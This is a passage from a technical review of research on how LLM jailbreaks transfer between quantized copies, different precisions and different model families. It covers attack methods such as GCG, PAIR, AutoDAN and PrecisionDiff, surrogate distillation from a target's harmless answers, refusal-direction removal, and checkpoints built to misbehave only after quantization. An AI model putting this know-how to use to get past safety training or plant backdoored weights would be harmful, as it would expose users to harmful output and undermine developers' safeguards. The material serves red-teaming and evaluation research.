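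The figures fit this account well. On the original model, PAIR beat role play by 25 points and AutoDAN beat it by 30. On the AWQ copy, PAIR was 3.5 points behind role play and AutoDAN was 1.8 points ahead. On the GPTQ copy, both were ahead by less than 6 points. The tuned prompts lost nearly all their advantage on the copies and did about as well as role-play stories written without reference to the target.

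Jailbreaks written in meaningful text probably also transfer better than gibberish. Quantization methods aim to preserve a model's ordinary behaviour, which includes following a story or an argument. A gibberish suffix is unlike the sample text that guides GPTQ and AWQ, so the quantized model may respond to it quite differently from the original. Once GCG's suffixes stopped working, nothing else in the prompt encouraged the model to comply. On the AWQ copy, requests with a replayed suffix succeeded 42.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for plain requests.

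PAIR's prompts are written in ordinary English, but they lost almost as many successes when replayed as GCG's suffixes did. The clearest difference in the data is between prompts that a search had tuned to the original model and prompts that it had not.

### Small numbers, harmless requests and three judges

With 56 requests, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 56), or about 13 points either way. The drops for PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG are too large to be chance. Chance could explain PAP's 13-point drop on the AWQ copy and role play's 7-point drop on the GPTQ copy. It could also explain the gap between PAP's drop and PAIR's 28-point drop on the AWQ copy, and every difference between the AWQ and GPTQ copies. Results for each request would allow a more sensitive comparison, because every model received the same requests.

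A bigger problem is that a third of the plain requests already succeeded on the original model, partly because many of them are harmless. One topic has eight questions about different meanings of "shot", including photography, espresso, flu vaccination, first aid and target shooting. Another includes how to "kill" a computer program. On the study's harm scale, requests at the four lowest levels are legal and ethical, so answering one is not a failure of safety training, whatever prompt surrounds it.

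Belkhiter and colleagues report that attacks replayed on the copies succeeded less often as the requests became more harmful, whereas the strongest attacks on the original worked about equally well at every harm level. If that is right, the overall averages overstate how well the tuned prompts transfer for the most harmful requests. But each level has only seven requests, so one answer changes its success rate by 14 percentage points.

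The choice of judge also changes the pattern. Besides human judges, the study used a rule that detects refusal phrases and a GPT model that sorts answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The table shows the jailbreaks' success rate on the original model, then their success rate when replayed on the AWQ copy.

| Prompt | Human judges | No refusal phrase | GPT judge, full compliance |
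|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 69.6 → 69.6 | 58.9 → 58.9 | 51.8 → 48.2 |
| PAP | 80.4 → 67.3 | 66.1 → 63.1 | 76.8 → 60.1 |
| PAIR | 94.6 → 66.1 | 92.9 → 58.9 | 60.7 → 28.6 |
| AutoDAN | 100 → 71.4 | 98.2 → 46.4 | 23.2 → 23.2 |
| GCG | 92.9 → 42.9 | 100 → 53.6 | 41.1 → 62.5 |

Only PAIR's success rate fell sharply under all three judges. By the GPT judge's count, AutoDAN's success rate did not fall, but it was already low on the original model, which complied fully with 23.2% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 30.4% of plain requests. Human judges, by contrast, scored AutoDAN at 100%.

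The rise for GCG may be an error in the published table. It is the only one of the study's 28 combinations of prompt type and model in which the GPT judge found more full compliance than the human judges found successes. Counting partial compliance as success does not help, because the GPT judge then counts 96.4% of the plain requests to the original model as successes.

The study therefore gives good evidence that PAIR prompts lose some of their effect on a compressed copy, and reasonable evidence that AutoDAN and GCG prompts do. Its results are not enough to rank the methods reliably or to estimate a transfer rate for a current model with stronger safety training.

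### From the copy back to the original

Belkhiter and colleagues could have tested the reverse direction with little extra work. They already had the original model, and their direct attacks on the AWQ copy had produced prompts tuned to that copy. They don't report trying those prompts on the original.

The selection effect should appear in both directions, since a search on either model favours prompts that exploit that model's quirks. The loss can still be larger in one direction if one model refuses more readily. Ignoring quirks, suppose a prompt needs a strength of 5 to jailbreak the copy and 6 to jailbreak the original. If a search on the original finds prompts with strengths from 6 to 8, all of them work on the copy. If a search on the copy finds prompts spread evenly from 5 to 7, half of them fail on the original. If the thresholds were swapped, prompts found on the copy would transfer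 better.

The AWQ copy of Vicuna was harder to attack with GCG than the original, but it also answered more plain requests, though that difference could be chance. It is therefore unclear which model had the higher threshold. Later studies of refusals at different precisions also find that the effect of quantization varies by model and method.

Other experiments confirm that attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) reports that adversarial texts made on BERT models transferred slightly worse than those made on other classifiers, while BERT models were much more robust to texts made on other models.

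In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for suffixes that jailbreak a model in one of two 16-bit formats, FP16 or BF16, but not in the other. For Mistral-7B, they found FP16-only suffixes for 92% of requests and BF16-only suffixes for 72%. They suggest that safety training in BF16 fits refusals to that format's rounding. But for Llama-2 7B, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, with FP16-only suffixes for 68% of requests and BF16-only suffixes for 72%.

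A jailbreak can also work on a compressed copy and fail on the original. Agnihotri and colleagues designed a suffix to do this with Qwen3-4B. With the suffix, the 4-bit copy complied with 46.2% of the harmful requests held back for testing, and the BF16 original complied with 32.6%. Without it, the figures were 44.1% and 35.9%. The suffix widened the gap mostly by making the original refuse more often. Because their search penalised success on the original, the result does not show how often an ordinary jailbreak found on the copy would fail on the original.

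A search of arXiv found no study that took jailbreaks from a quantized chat model and replayed them on its full-precision original, though the search did not cover work published only elsewhere. Recent work on compressed models tends to test transfer in other directions. For example, Cai and colleagues made about 30,000 prompts, many of them on AWQ-quantized copies of Llama and Qwen models with 70 and 72 billion weights, but replayed them only on much smaller models.

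The closest evidence on whether attacks transfer from compressed to full language models concerns pruning. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers built on language models to resist attacks. Generating practice attacks on the full model takes a lot of compute, so they generated them on a pruned copy and used them to train the full model. The full model would have learned little from attacks that did not affect it, so how well it resists new attacks after training is an indirect measure of transfer.

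Before this training, a GCG attack on a classifier based on Pythia-1.4B succeeded 97% of the time. Training with practice attacks from an unpruned model lowered the success rate to 26%. When the practice attacks came from a model with the least important 25% of neurons in certain layers removed, the rate was 33%. It was 89% when 50% were removed, and 95% when 25% were removed at random. Which neurons were removed mattered at least as much as how many. However, the practice attacks changed the model's internal activations, while a chat user can change only the text.

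Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closer to the situation of a chat user. They trained smaller models to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks found on the trained models transferred better to the target than jailbreaks found on the same models before this training. The smaller models came from other model families, so they were not compressed copies in the usual sense. In one case, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights was trained to imitate a Gemma model with 27 billion.

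*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) tested whether attacks on compressed image classifiers transfer to the uncompressed originals, using 19 pairs of networks. Transfer reached 100% in the best cases, and compressed networks that more closely resembled their originals were more useful to the attacker.

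## Prompts that succeed at one precision and fail at another

A prompt can succeed on a compressed copy because the copy refuses less often than the original. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on two small Qwen models with SORRY-Bench, a list of requests that a chat model should refuse, and had a language model judge the answers. They put five example exchanges before each request, which made the answers more coherent. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version complied with.

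| Model | BF16 original | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.7 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 77.6 |

The larger model's compliance changed only slightly, and in both directions. Of 300 requests, the original complied with 44, the INT4 copy with 57 and the AWQ copy with 33. Differences of that size could be chance. The effect was clearer on a second test made up of requests to deceive someone, where compliance rose from 42.7% in the original to 53.7% in the INT4 copy.

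The smaller model's 21-point rise at INT4 is too large to be chance, but much of it comes from incoherent answers. Agnihotri and colleagues flagged an answer as incoherent if it kept repeating the same short sequences of words. They flagged 3% of the original's answers and 42% of the INT4 copy's. Only 261 of the INT4 copy's 450 answers were coherent, so at most 58% of requests got an answer that was both coherent and harmful. For the original, that figure is at least 54%. Coherent harmful answers rose by no more than about 4 points, and may not have risen at all. The INT4 copy also scored 9% on a programming test, compared with 41% for the original.

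Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, separated these effects in eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. The refusal rate measured by a phrase-matching judge was 4.7 points lower at 4 bits than at 16. Using human labels for a sample of answers, they estimated that 2.6 of those points came from answers that complied with the harmful request, 1.0 from harmless answers that did not refuse, such as rambling, and 1.1 from refusals the judge missed. The estimate assumes that the judge's errors are equally common at both precisions, which their sample was too small to confirm.

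Larger drops also occur. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed copies of six models with each model's most precise version. The models had at most about 7 billion weights each. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate for each format.

| Format | Largest change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 |
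| Q4_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 |

Q4_K_M, GPTQ and AWQ use similar numbers of bits but had very different effects on refusals. Software could explain part of the difference, because GGUF files such as Q4_K_M usually run in different software from the other two. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies had refusal rates at least 10 percentage points below the original's, while the measured quality of their ordinary text held up, so checking only text quality would have missed the problem.

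### The same ready-made jailbreaks at 4 and 16 bits

These results compare how often each version refuses, not whether jailbreaks transfer. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested the same jailbreaks on 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection based on tactics that real users have tried. They were not tuned to either version, so the experiment does not show how well jailbreaks found by searching on the 4-bit version would transfer. For ready-made prompts, transfer rates in both directions can be calculated from the published counts.

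| Model and number of prompts | Work at 16 bits | Work at 4 bits | Work at both | Transfer from 4 to 16 bits | Transfer from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 400 | 180 | 139 | 126 | 91% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, another 200 | 90 | 61 | 56 | 92% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 200 | 97 | 107 | 78 | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B, 200 | 47 | 67 | 43 | 64% | 91% |

Most ready-made jailbreaks that worked on a 4-bit copy also worked on the original, but the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the model. The figure for Qwen3-4B is probably too low, because its copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original on these 200 prompts but only 3.8 points more often on 400 others.

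The two transfer rates in each row have the same numerator, the number of prompts that work on both versions, so on a fixed set of prompts the rate is always higher from the version that is harder to jailbreak. Llama's copy complied less than the original, so prompts that worked on the copy reliably worked on the original too. But a tester who discarded the prompts that failed on the copy would have missed 54 of the 180 that worked on the original. With Qwen3-4B, the tester would have missed only 4 of 47, but 24 prompts that worked on the copy failed on the original.

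Part of the loss has nothing to do with precision, as a second experiment by Kaya shows. Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and tested whether the model would continue, which put many answers on the border between compliance and refusal. When the models always chose the most probable token, Llama's 16-bit and 4-bit versions each gave harmful answers to 172 of 562 requests, but only 120 requests got a harmful answer from both, a transfer rate of 70%. When the models chose tokens partly at random, as hosted models usually do, a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4% of requests, while two runs of the same 16-bit model disagreed on 18.9%.

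A fair measure of transfer needs a baseline in which each prompt runs twice on the source model. If only 70% of successes repeat there, a 70% transfer rate means that precision made no difference.

### Copies with the same number of bits can behave differently

Kaya's Llama copy complied with jailbreaks 10 percentage points less often than the original, but it was not better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original.

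To find out why it had changed, Kaya compared real rounding with other changes of the same size. If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the 4-bit copy is W + E. Kaya also used weights of the form W + aE, where the number a makes the error larger or smaller, or reverses it.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in compliance with jailbreaks, in points |
|---|---|
| Error reversed (a = −1) | +3.7 |
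| Half the error (a = ½) | −5.8 |
| Full error (a = 1) | −10.7 |
| Double the error (a = 2) | −17.8 |
| Six random errors of the same size as E | −7.3 to +6.5, average −1.1 |

The change in behaviour grew with the rounding error and seems to have reversed when the error was reversed, although the result for the reversed error could be chance. Random errors of the same size shifted behaviour in either direction, and their effects nearly averaged out. The direction of the shift therefore came mostly from the pattern of rounding, which depends on the compression method. Compliance fell by 16.0 points in an MXFP4 copy of the same model and by 5.2 points in a GPTQ copy, but did not clearly change in an AWQ or a Q4_K_M copy.

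This helps explain why published results conflict. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often than the original, and the GPTQ copy refused 21 points less often. In Kaya's tests, the GPTQ copy complied less often than the original, and the AWQ copy complied about as often. The two studies used different prompts and made their copies with different software. A result for "Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits" may therefore apply only to the specific file tested.

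Copies at 8 bits are more reliable stand-ins for the full-precision model. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in compliance after correction for the number of tests. Abbas and colleagues found one exception among their eight models, SmolLM2-1.7B, which refused about 10 points more often at 8 bits.

### PrecisionDiff searches for disagreement

Wang and colleagues found the FP16-only and BF16-only suffixes described earlier with PrecisionDiff, a tool they built. An ordinary suffix search rewards text that makes a compliant answer more probable on one model. PrecisionDiff runs two versions of the same model and rewards text that makes compliance more probable on the lower-precision version and refusal more probable on the higher-precision one. A suffix that jailbreaks both versions therefore scores badly.

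They tried 50 harmful requests on each of four models with about 7 billion weights. On average, the search succeeded for 84% of requests between BF16 and FP16, 83% between BF16 and INT16, and 99.5% between INT16 and INT8. They treat FP16 as the lower-precision format because developers usually train in BF16, although FP16 has finer steps.

Wang and colleagues report that more than two-thirds of harmful requests can get past a model's safety training when the inference precision changes, but each request also needed a suffix found by searching for text that exploits the difference between two particular formats. Their statement that this happens "solely by changing inference precision" therefore overstates the result.

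These figures also come from a deliberate search for disagreements, so they are not failure rates for ordinary transfer. For each request, PrecisionDiff searches for up to 500 steps and counts a success if the two versions disagree at any step. If the versions disagreed at only 1% of steps, independently, a 500-step search would find at least one disagreement 99% of the time.

The table compares this method with other search methods, limited to 200 steps, and shows how much the reward matters. Each figure is the percentage of requests for which a method found a disagreement between BF16 and FP16.

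| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2 | 0 |
| Fuzzing (automated random edits) | 8 | 0 |
| Genetic search (recombining the best candidates) | 8 | 0 |
| GCG on the FP16 version only | 50 | 8 |
| PrecisionDiff | 72 | 68 |

Random changes to a prompt almost never found a disagreement between the two versions. GCG, the ordinary suffix search, found one for half the requests on Vicuna, but a rate of about one step in 300 would be enough to produce that figure over 200 steps. The suffix that GCG ends with could still work on both versions. Wang and colleagues argue that such a search tends to move away from prompts on which the versions disagree, towards prompts that the model complies with more firmly. They do not report how often GCG's final suffixes transferred.

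PrecisionDiff found disagreements between 16-bit models and their 8-bit integer versions for almost every request, while Kaya's 8-bit copies complied about as often as the originals. Both results can be true because nearly every request has some wording that makes the two versions respond differently, but few ordinary prompts use it.

One of the paper's explanations conflicts with its data. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training under quantization makes a model more consistent across precisions. They base this on Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on top of 4-bit weights, which they say had the lowest success rates. But Llama-2 had lower rates for all three pairs of formats, such as 68% between BF16 and FP16, compared with 78% for Guanaco. It is still unknown whether recent models trained at low precision are more consistent.

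### One suffix for many requests

PrecisionDiff makes a new suffix for each request. Agnihotri and colleagues set a harder test for the Qwen3-4B suffix described earlier, tuning it on 24 requests and trying it on 426 others. It widened the gap in compliance between the INT4 copy and the BF16 original only from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points, mostly because the original refused more. At least in this model, a single shared suffix was therefore far less effective at making the two versions respond differently than suffixes made for individual requests.

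Those figures come from a language model trained to recognise harmful answers, and the choice of judge made a large difference. A rule that looks for refusal phrases put the gap at 35 points and the copy's compliance at 80%, while the trained judge put the copy's compliance at 46%. So at least 144 of the copy's 426 answers contained no stock refusal but did not do what the request asked.

In a sample of 64 requests, the suffix raised the number of INT4 answers that opened with "Sure" from 2 to 37, and the number of BF16 answers that opened with a refusal from 14 to 33. The search had rewarded only a compliant opening, and many of the INT4 answers went no further. PrecisionDiff's success rates also depend on a phrase check of each answer's first sentence, so they would probably be lower if a judge read the whole answers.

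Even among trained judges, the choice of judge can affect the measured compliance rate more than precision does. On SORRY-Bench, the same BF16 model complied with 14.7% of requests in the first test and 35.9% in this one. That 21-point difference is much larger than the gap between INT4 and BF16 in either test. The two tests used different judges, but their prompts may also have differed.

### Margin

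Rounding matters most for prompts that barely work. A prompt's margin, m, is how far it pushes a model past the border between refusal and compliance. For example, m could be the log-probability that the model starts to comply minus the log-probability that it starts to refuse, so the prompt works if m is positive. If rounding changes the margin by ε on another version of the model, the prompt still works there if m + ε is positive.

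Suppose ε follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the chance that a prompt found on the copy also works on the original, first if the two versions are equally hard to jailbreak on average, and then if the original is 1 unit harder.

| Margin on the copy | Original equally hard | Original harder by 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
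| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% |

Prompts with a large margin nearly always transfer, but those with a small margin transfer only slightly more than half the time, or less. PrecisionDiff deliberately keeps its prompts' margins near zero, where even the difference between two 16-bit formats can change whether a prompt succeeds.

The best evidence for this account comes from other kinds of models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers during training, and compared their choices between pairs of answers before and after quantization. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of the changed choices had an original margin of less than two units of rounding noise. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which tested mostly image classifiers, found that margin predicted well which inputs an 8-bit copy would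 label differently. Margin was no longer a useful predictor when the copy was broken, because then even confident decisions changed.

*The Vulnerability Window* used chat models to judge other models' answers, and some of them changed their decisions more often than normally distributed noise would cause. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%. Judges also changed some decisions with margins of three to five noise units. The survival rates in the table are therefore probably too high for large margins. None of these experiments measured the margins of jailbreaks.

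The amount of noise depends on the number of bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the attention cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, but not the weights. Across six models, 0.4% to 20% of refusals turned into compliance at 4 bits, compared with 50% to 96% at 2 bits. A tester can therefore learn very little about the original model from a plain request that succeeds at 2 bits.

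Refusal totals can hide these changes. Mistral-7B refused 114 of 320 requests at 16 bits and 107 with a 4-bit cache. With the 4-bit cache, it complied with 23 requests it had refused at 16 bits and refused 16 it had answered.

A borderline result can also change depending on which other prompts the model processes at the same time. Abbas and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to SmolLM2-1.7B in groups of eight, then shuffled the groups and sent them again. One answer changed between refusal and non-refusal at 16 bits, compared with 35 under a common 8-bit method that also rounds activations. In a separate multiple-choice test, 4-bit copies that kept 16-bit activations were about as stable as the originals.

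A tester who works only with a compressed copy can measure the margin only on that copy, and some of that margin may come from the copy's own quirks. The prompts that Belkhiter and colleagues tuned to Vicuna seem to have relied on Vicuna's quirks in the same way. A large margin is therefore a good sign that a prompt will also work at full precision, but not a guarantee. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested a related measure, the strength of a jailbreak, as a predictor of transfer between different models.

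### Checkpoints built to misbehave after quantization

The differences between copies and originals described so far are accidental effects of rounding, but someone can also create them deliberately. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who alters an open-weight model and uploads it to a public site. The model behaves well at full precision, so it passes safety tests and scores well on benchmarks, but it misbehaves when users quantize it to run on their own machines.

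This is possible because rounding discards information. In the example at the start, 0.09 and 0.12 would both become 0.10. Two full-precision models can therefore behave differently and still produce the same compressed copy.

Song and colleagues built models that, once quantized, answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones or inserted advertisements. Their highest success rate for getting harmful answers from a quantized model was 97.7%. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the threat to GGUF files and reports that jailbreak rates differed sharply before and after quantization.

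A jailbreak that works on such a copy may work only because of the tampering, so its success is not evidence that it would work on the developer's original model, or even on the full-precision file the user made the copy from. Testing that file does not show that the copy is safe, since the attacker designed the file to pass. Downloading weights from the original developer removes most of this risk. Sending plain harmful requests to the copy can also reveal tampering, because a model altered to answer them will often do so without a jailbreak.

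## Twenty open models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters

A compressed copy starts from the same weights as its original, but someone whose target is too large to run, or has secret weights, must search for jailbreaks on a different model, often a much smaller one. Angell and colleagues measured how well jailbreaks carry over between 20 open-weight chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen). Each model served as the source of jailbreaks for the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs.

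The 10,329 prompts came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that puts 313 harmful requests into 33 jailbreak formats, such as role play, persuasion and encoded text. Like the prompts in Kaya's experiment, they were ready-made rather than tuned to each source model.

### Strength and success

Each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant reply, to 1, for an answer that fully helps with the harmful request. A prompt's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of them. For example, if one answer scores 1 and nine score 0, the prompt has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

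Scores often varied widely between answers to the same prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, they ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest, so a study that collects one answer per prompt can easily misjudge the prompt. Strength is related to margin, but a prompt can still have low strength on a small model that never refuses, because the model's answers are poor.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, counting a highest score of at least 0.5 as a success. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every success on the target was stronger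 on the source than every failure.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a high transfer rate. If 3,000 prompts work on the source and only 100 of them work on the target, and those 100 are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 but the transfer rate is 3.3%. Angell and colleagues also averaged the AUROC over both directions for each pair of models, so their main result cannot show whether jailbreaks transfer from small models to large ones as well as from large to small, which is what someone testing at home would most like to know.

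### Similarity measured on harmless prompts

Angell and colleagues compared two models by finding, for each prompt, which other prompts had the closest activations in each model, then measuring how similar the two sets of prompts were. Comparing the activations number by number would be of little use, because they are lists of numbers that can differ between models in length and in what each position represents.

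In the following toy example, each of five harmless prompts has one nearest neighbour.

| Prompt | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Explanation of rain | Poem about cats |
| Explanation of rain | Poem about rain | Poem about rain |
| Poem about cats | Poem about rain | Poem about rain |

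The models agree on four links and disagree on the poem about rain, which model A places by topic and model B by form. That makes six different links in total, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The real measure used 10,000 harmless instructions with 100 neighbours each, so a similarity of 0.5 means two models share about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

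Because the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend directly on how a model refuses. However, Angell and colleagues read the activations about four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth best predicted transfer. This choice probably makes the link look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

### Similar models had similar weaknesses

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so transfer did not require similarity. This may be because some jailbreak formats work well on nearly every model.

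The link was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, where the AUROC rose fairly steadily with similarity. Angell and colleagues conclude that the link strengthens with scale, but only six of the 20 models are that large: three Llamas, two Qwens and one Gemma. They form 15 pairs, four of them within a family. The link may also look weaker among small models for a reason unrelated to safety, since a model that cannot decode an encoded request will fail to answer it whether or not it would have refused.

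Similar models also tend to share a developer, training data and safety training, any of which could make them vulnerable to the same prompts. A correlation across existing models can't separate these causes, so Angell and colleagues also changed how similar the models were.

### Surrogates made by distillation

In the experiment mentioned earlier, each surrogate (the student) was trained to imitate how a target (the teacher) answered 52,000 harmless instructions. The experiment used three pairs of models from different families. The training data also included refusals that the student itself had written, so that it would not forget how to refuse.

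When Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per hundred to about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity came from the same dataset as the training instructions, so the rise might be smaller on unfamiliar prompts.

Jailbreaks found on the student after training worked better on the teacher, and the ready-made prompts also transferred better. Among the ready-made prompts that were strong on the student, the average success score on the teacher rose during training in all three pairs, whichever cut-off for "strong" Angell and colleagues used. A provider that refuses every harmful request can therefore still reveal enough through its harmless answers to help someone build a better surrogate.

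This is the study's best evidence that similarity causes transfer, but the gain could also arise because training changes which prompts are strong on the student. Suppose four prompts are strong on it at first, and they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on the teacher, an average of 0.55. If the added refusals make the student resist the last two, the remaining two average 0.85, even though the models have not become more alike. Training a student on its own harmless answers and the same refusals would show how much of the gain comes from this selection. The timing is also inconclusive, because similarity jumped early and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that the two differed because they measured similarity at only one layer.

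Distilling one model into another from the same family, such as a Llama with 8 billion parameters into one with 3 billion, hardly changed similarity. Angell and colleagues point out that developers often distil their small models from larger ones or train both on the same data. Someone who already has a small model from the target's family may therefore gain little from training it further.

### The refusal direction

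Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that similar models share those flaws. Other researchers have looked at a more specific part of those representations, called the refusal direction. It is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests less, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

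Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether the refusal direction v explains which suffixes transfer. A suffix's push away from refusal is a·v − a′·v, where a is the activation for the request alone and a′ is the activation with the suffix added. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests.

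Push was the best single predictor of success in most of the tests. When push rose by one standard deviation, the odds of success rose about 3.6-fold on Llama-3.2-1B and 35-fold on Llama-2 7B, with Vicuna 13B and Qwen2.5-3B in between. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. In a smaller test between models, push also predicted which suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama to find a pattern. Llama was harder to jailbreak, so this difference fits the earlier point that prompts that work on a resistant model usually work on a weaker one.

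Ball and colleagues' two interventions had the predicted effects, but the effects were small, and neither intervention tested transfer between models. In the first, they changed the suffix search on Llama-3.2-1B to reward push. The best version raised success on a set of 20 requests from 1.4% to 2.1%, while too large a reward lowered it to 0.9%. In the second, they rephrased requests to align them more or less with the refusal direction. The change in alignment correlated only weakly with the change in success (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama).

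The refusal direction can explain such transfer only if different models have matching directions. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that some do, once a rotation has lined up the models' activations. They transferred the direction from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which, unlike Llama, has no attention mechanism. Removing the rotated direction raised the share of harmful requests that Falcon-Mamba answered from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction raised it to 41.5%, and removing a random direction lowered it to 9.0%. The evidence was weaker for a third design, RWKV-6, because removing even a random direction raised the share from 3.0% to 32.3%, while removing the direction from Llama raised it to 54.7%.

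These edits change the model's internals, so they show that two models refuse in a similar way, not that the same prompts defeat them.

### Models with the same training and different jailbreaks

Two models can match in this way and still be jailbroken by different prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 75 runs of pretraining (the initial training to predict text), three on each of 25 versions of the training text. Two copies of the model from each run received the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order. Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

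The table shows how similarly prompts worked on pairs of models. The first figure is the correlation between how often each prompt worked on the two models, corrected for the randomness of their answers. Among prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, the second figure is the share that also did so on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
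|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data agreed much less than models from the same run. Changing the data as well caused a much smaller further drop. The format that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Even two runs with the same data, starting weights, random seed and hardware produced models that correlated at only 0.851, because of tiny numerical differences between the two computations.

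The judge overcounted failures to refuse, and human readers in an audit agreed with only about half of those verdicts. But when two of the researchers labelled answers from four of the models by hand, pairs that shared a run still agreed more than pairs that did not.

Chang and colleagues also took refusal directions from one run and rotated them for use in another. On plain harmful requests, removing the rotated direction had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own, while removing the unrotated direction had almost no effect. The runs' refusal directions were thus largely interchangeable after rotation, but the runs were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks, so a shared refusal direction cannot fully explain transfer. The differences presumably arise earlier, in how far a particular prompt moves each model along its refusal direction.

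Strong prompts still carried over well. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on a model from another run of the same data, where they worked 93% as often. This supports Angell and colleagues' finding that a prompt's strength matters for transfer. It also fits the earlier account, in which a prompt's effect is partly shared between models and partly specific to one model.

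### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal states

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. It distinguishes attacks that change a model's input, such as text jailbreaks, from attacks that change its internal activations.

Suppose a model turns a prompt into two internal numbers, (3, 1), multiplies them by the weights (2, −1), and adds the results to get an output of 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A second model stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3), and has the weights (−1, 2), so its output is also 5. If a change to the prompt turns the first model's numbers into (2, 2), the second model's numbers also become (2, 2), and both outputs fall to 2. But if an attacker subtracts 1 directly from each model's first internal number, the first model's output falls to 3 and the second's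 rises to 6.

If one model computes w·φ(x), another can compute the same function with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Changing x affects both outputs equally, but adding δ to the activations changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best internal attack on the first model has on average about 1.2% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to move the output in the wrong direction as in the right one.

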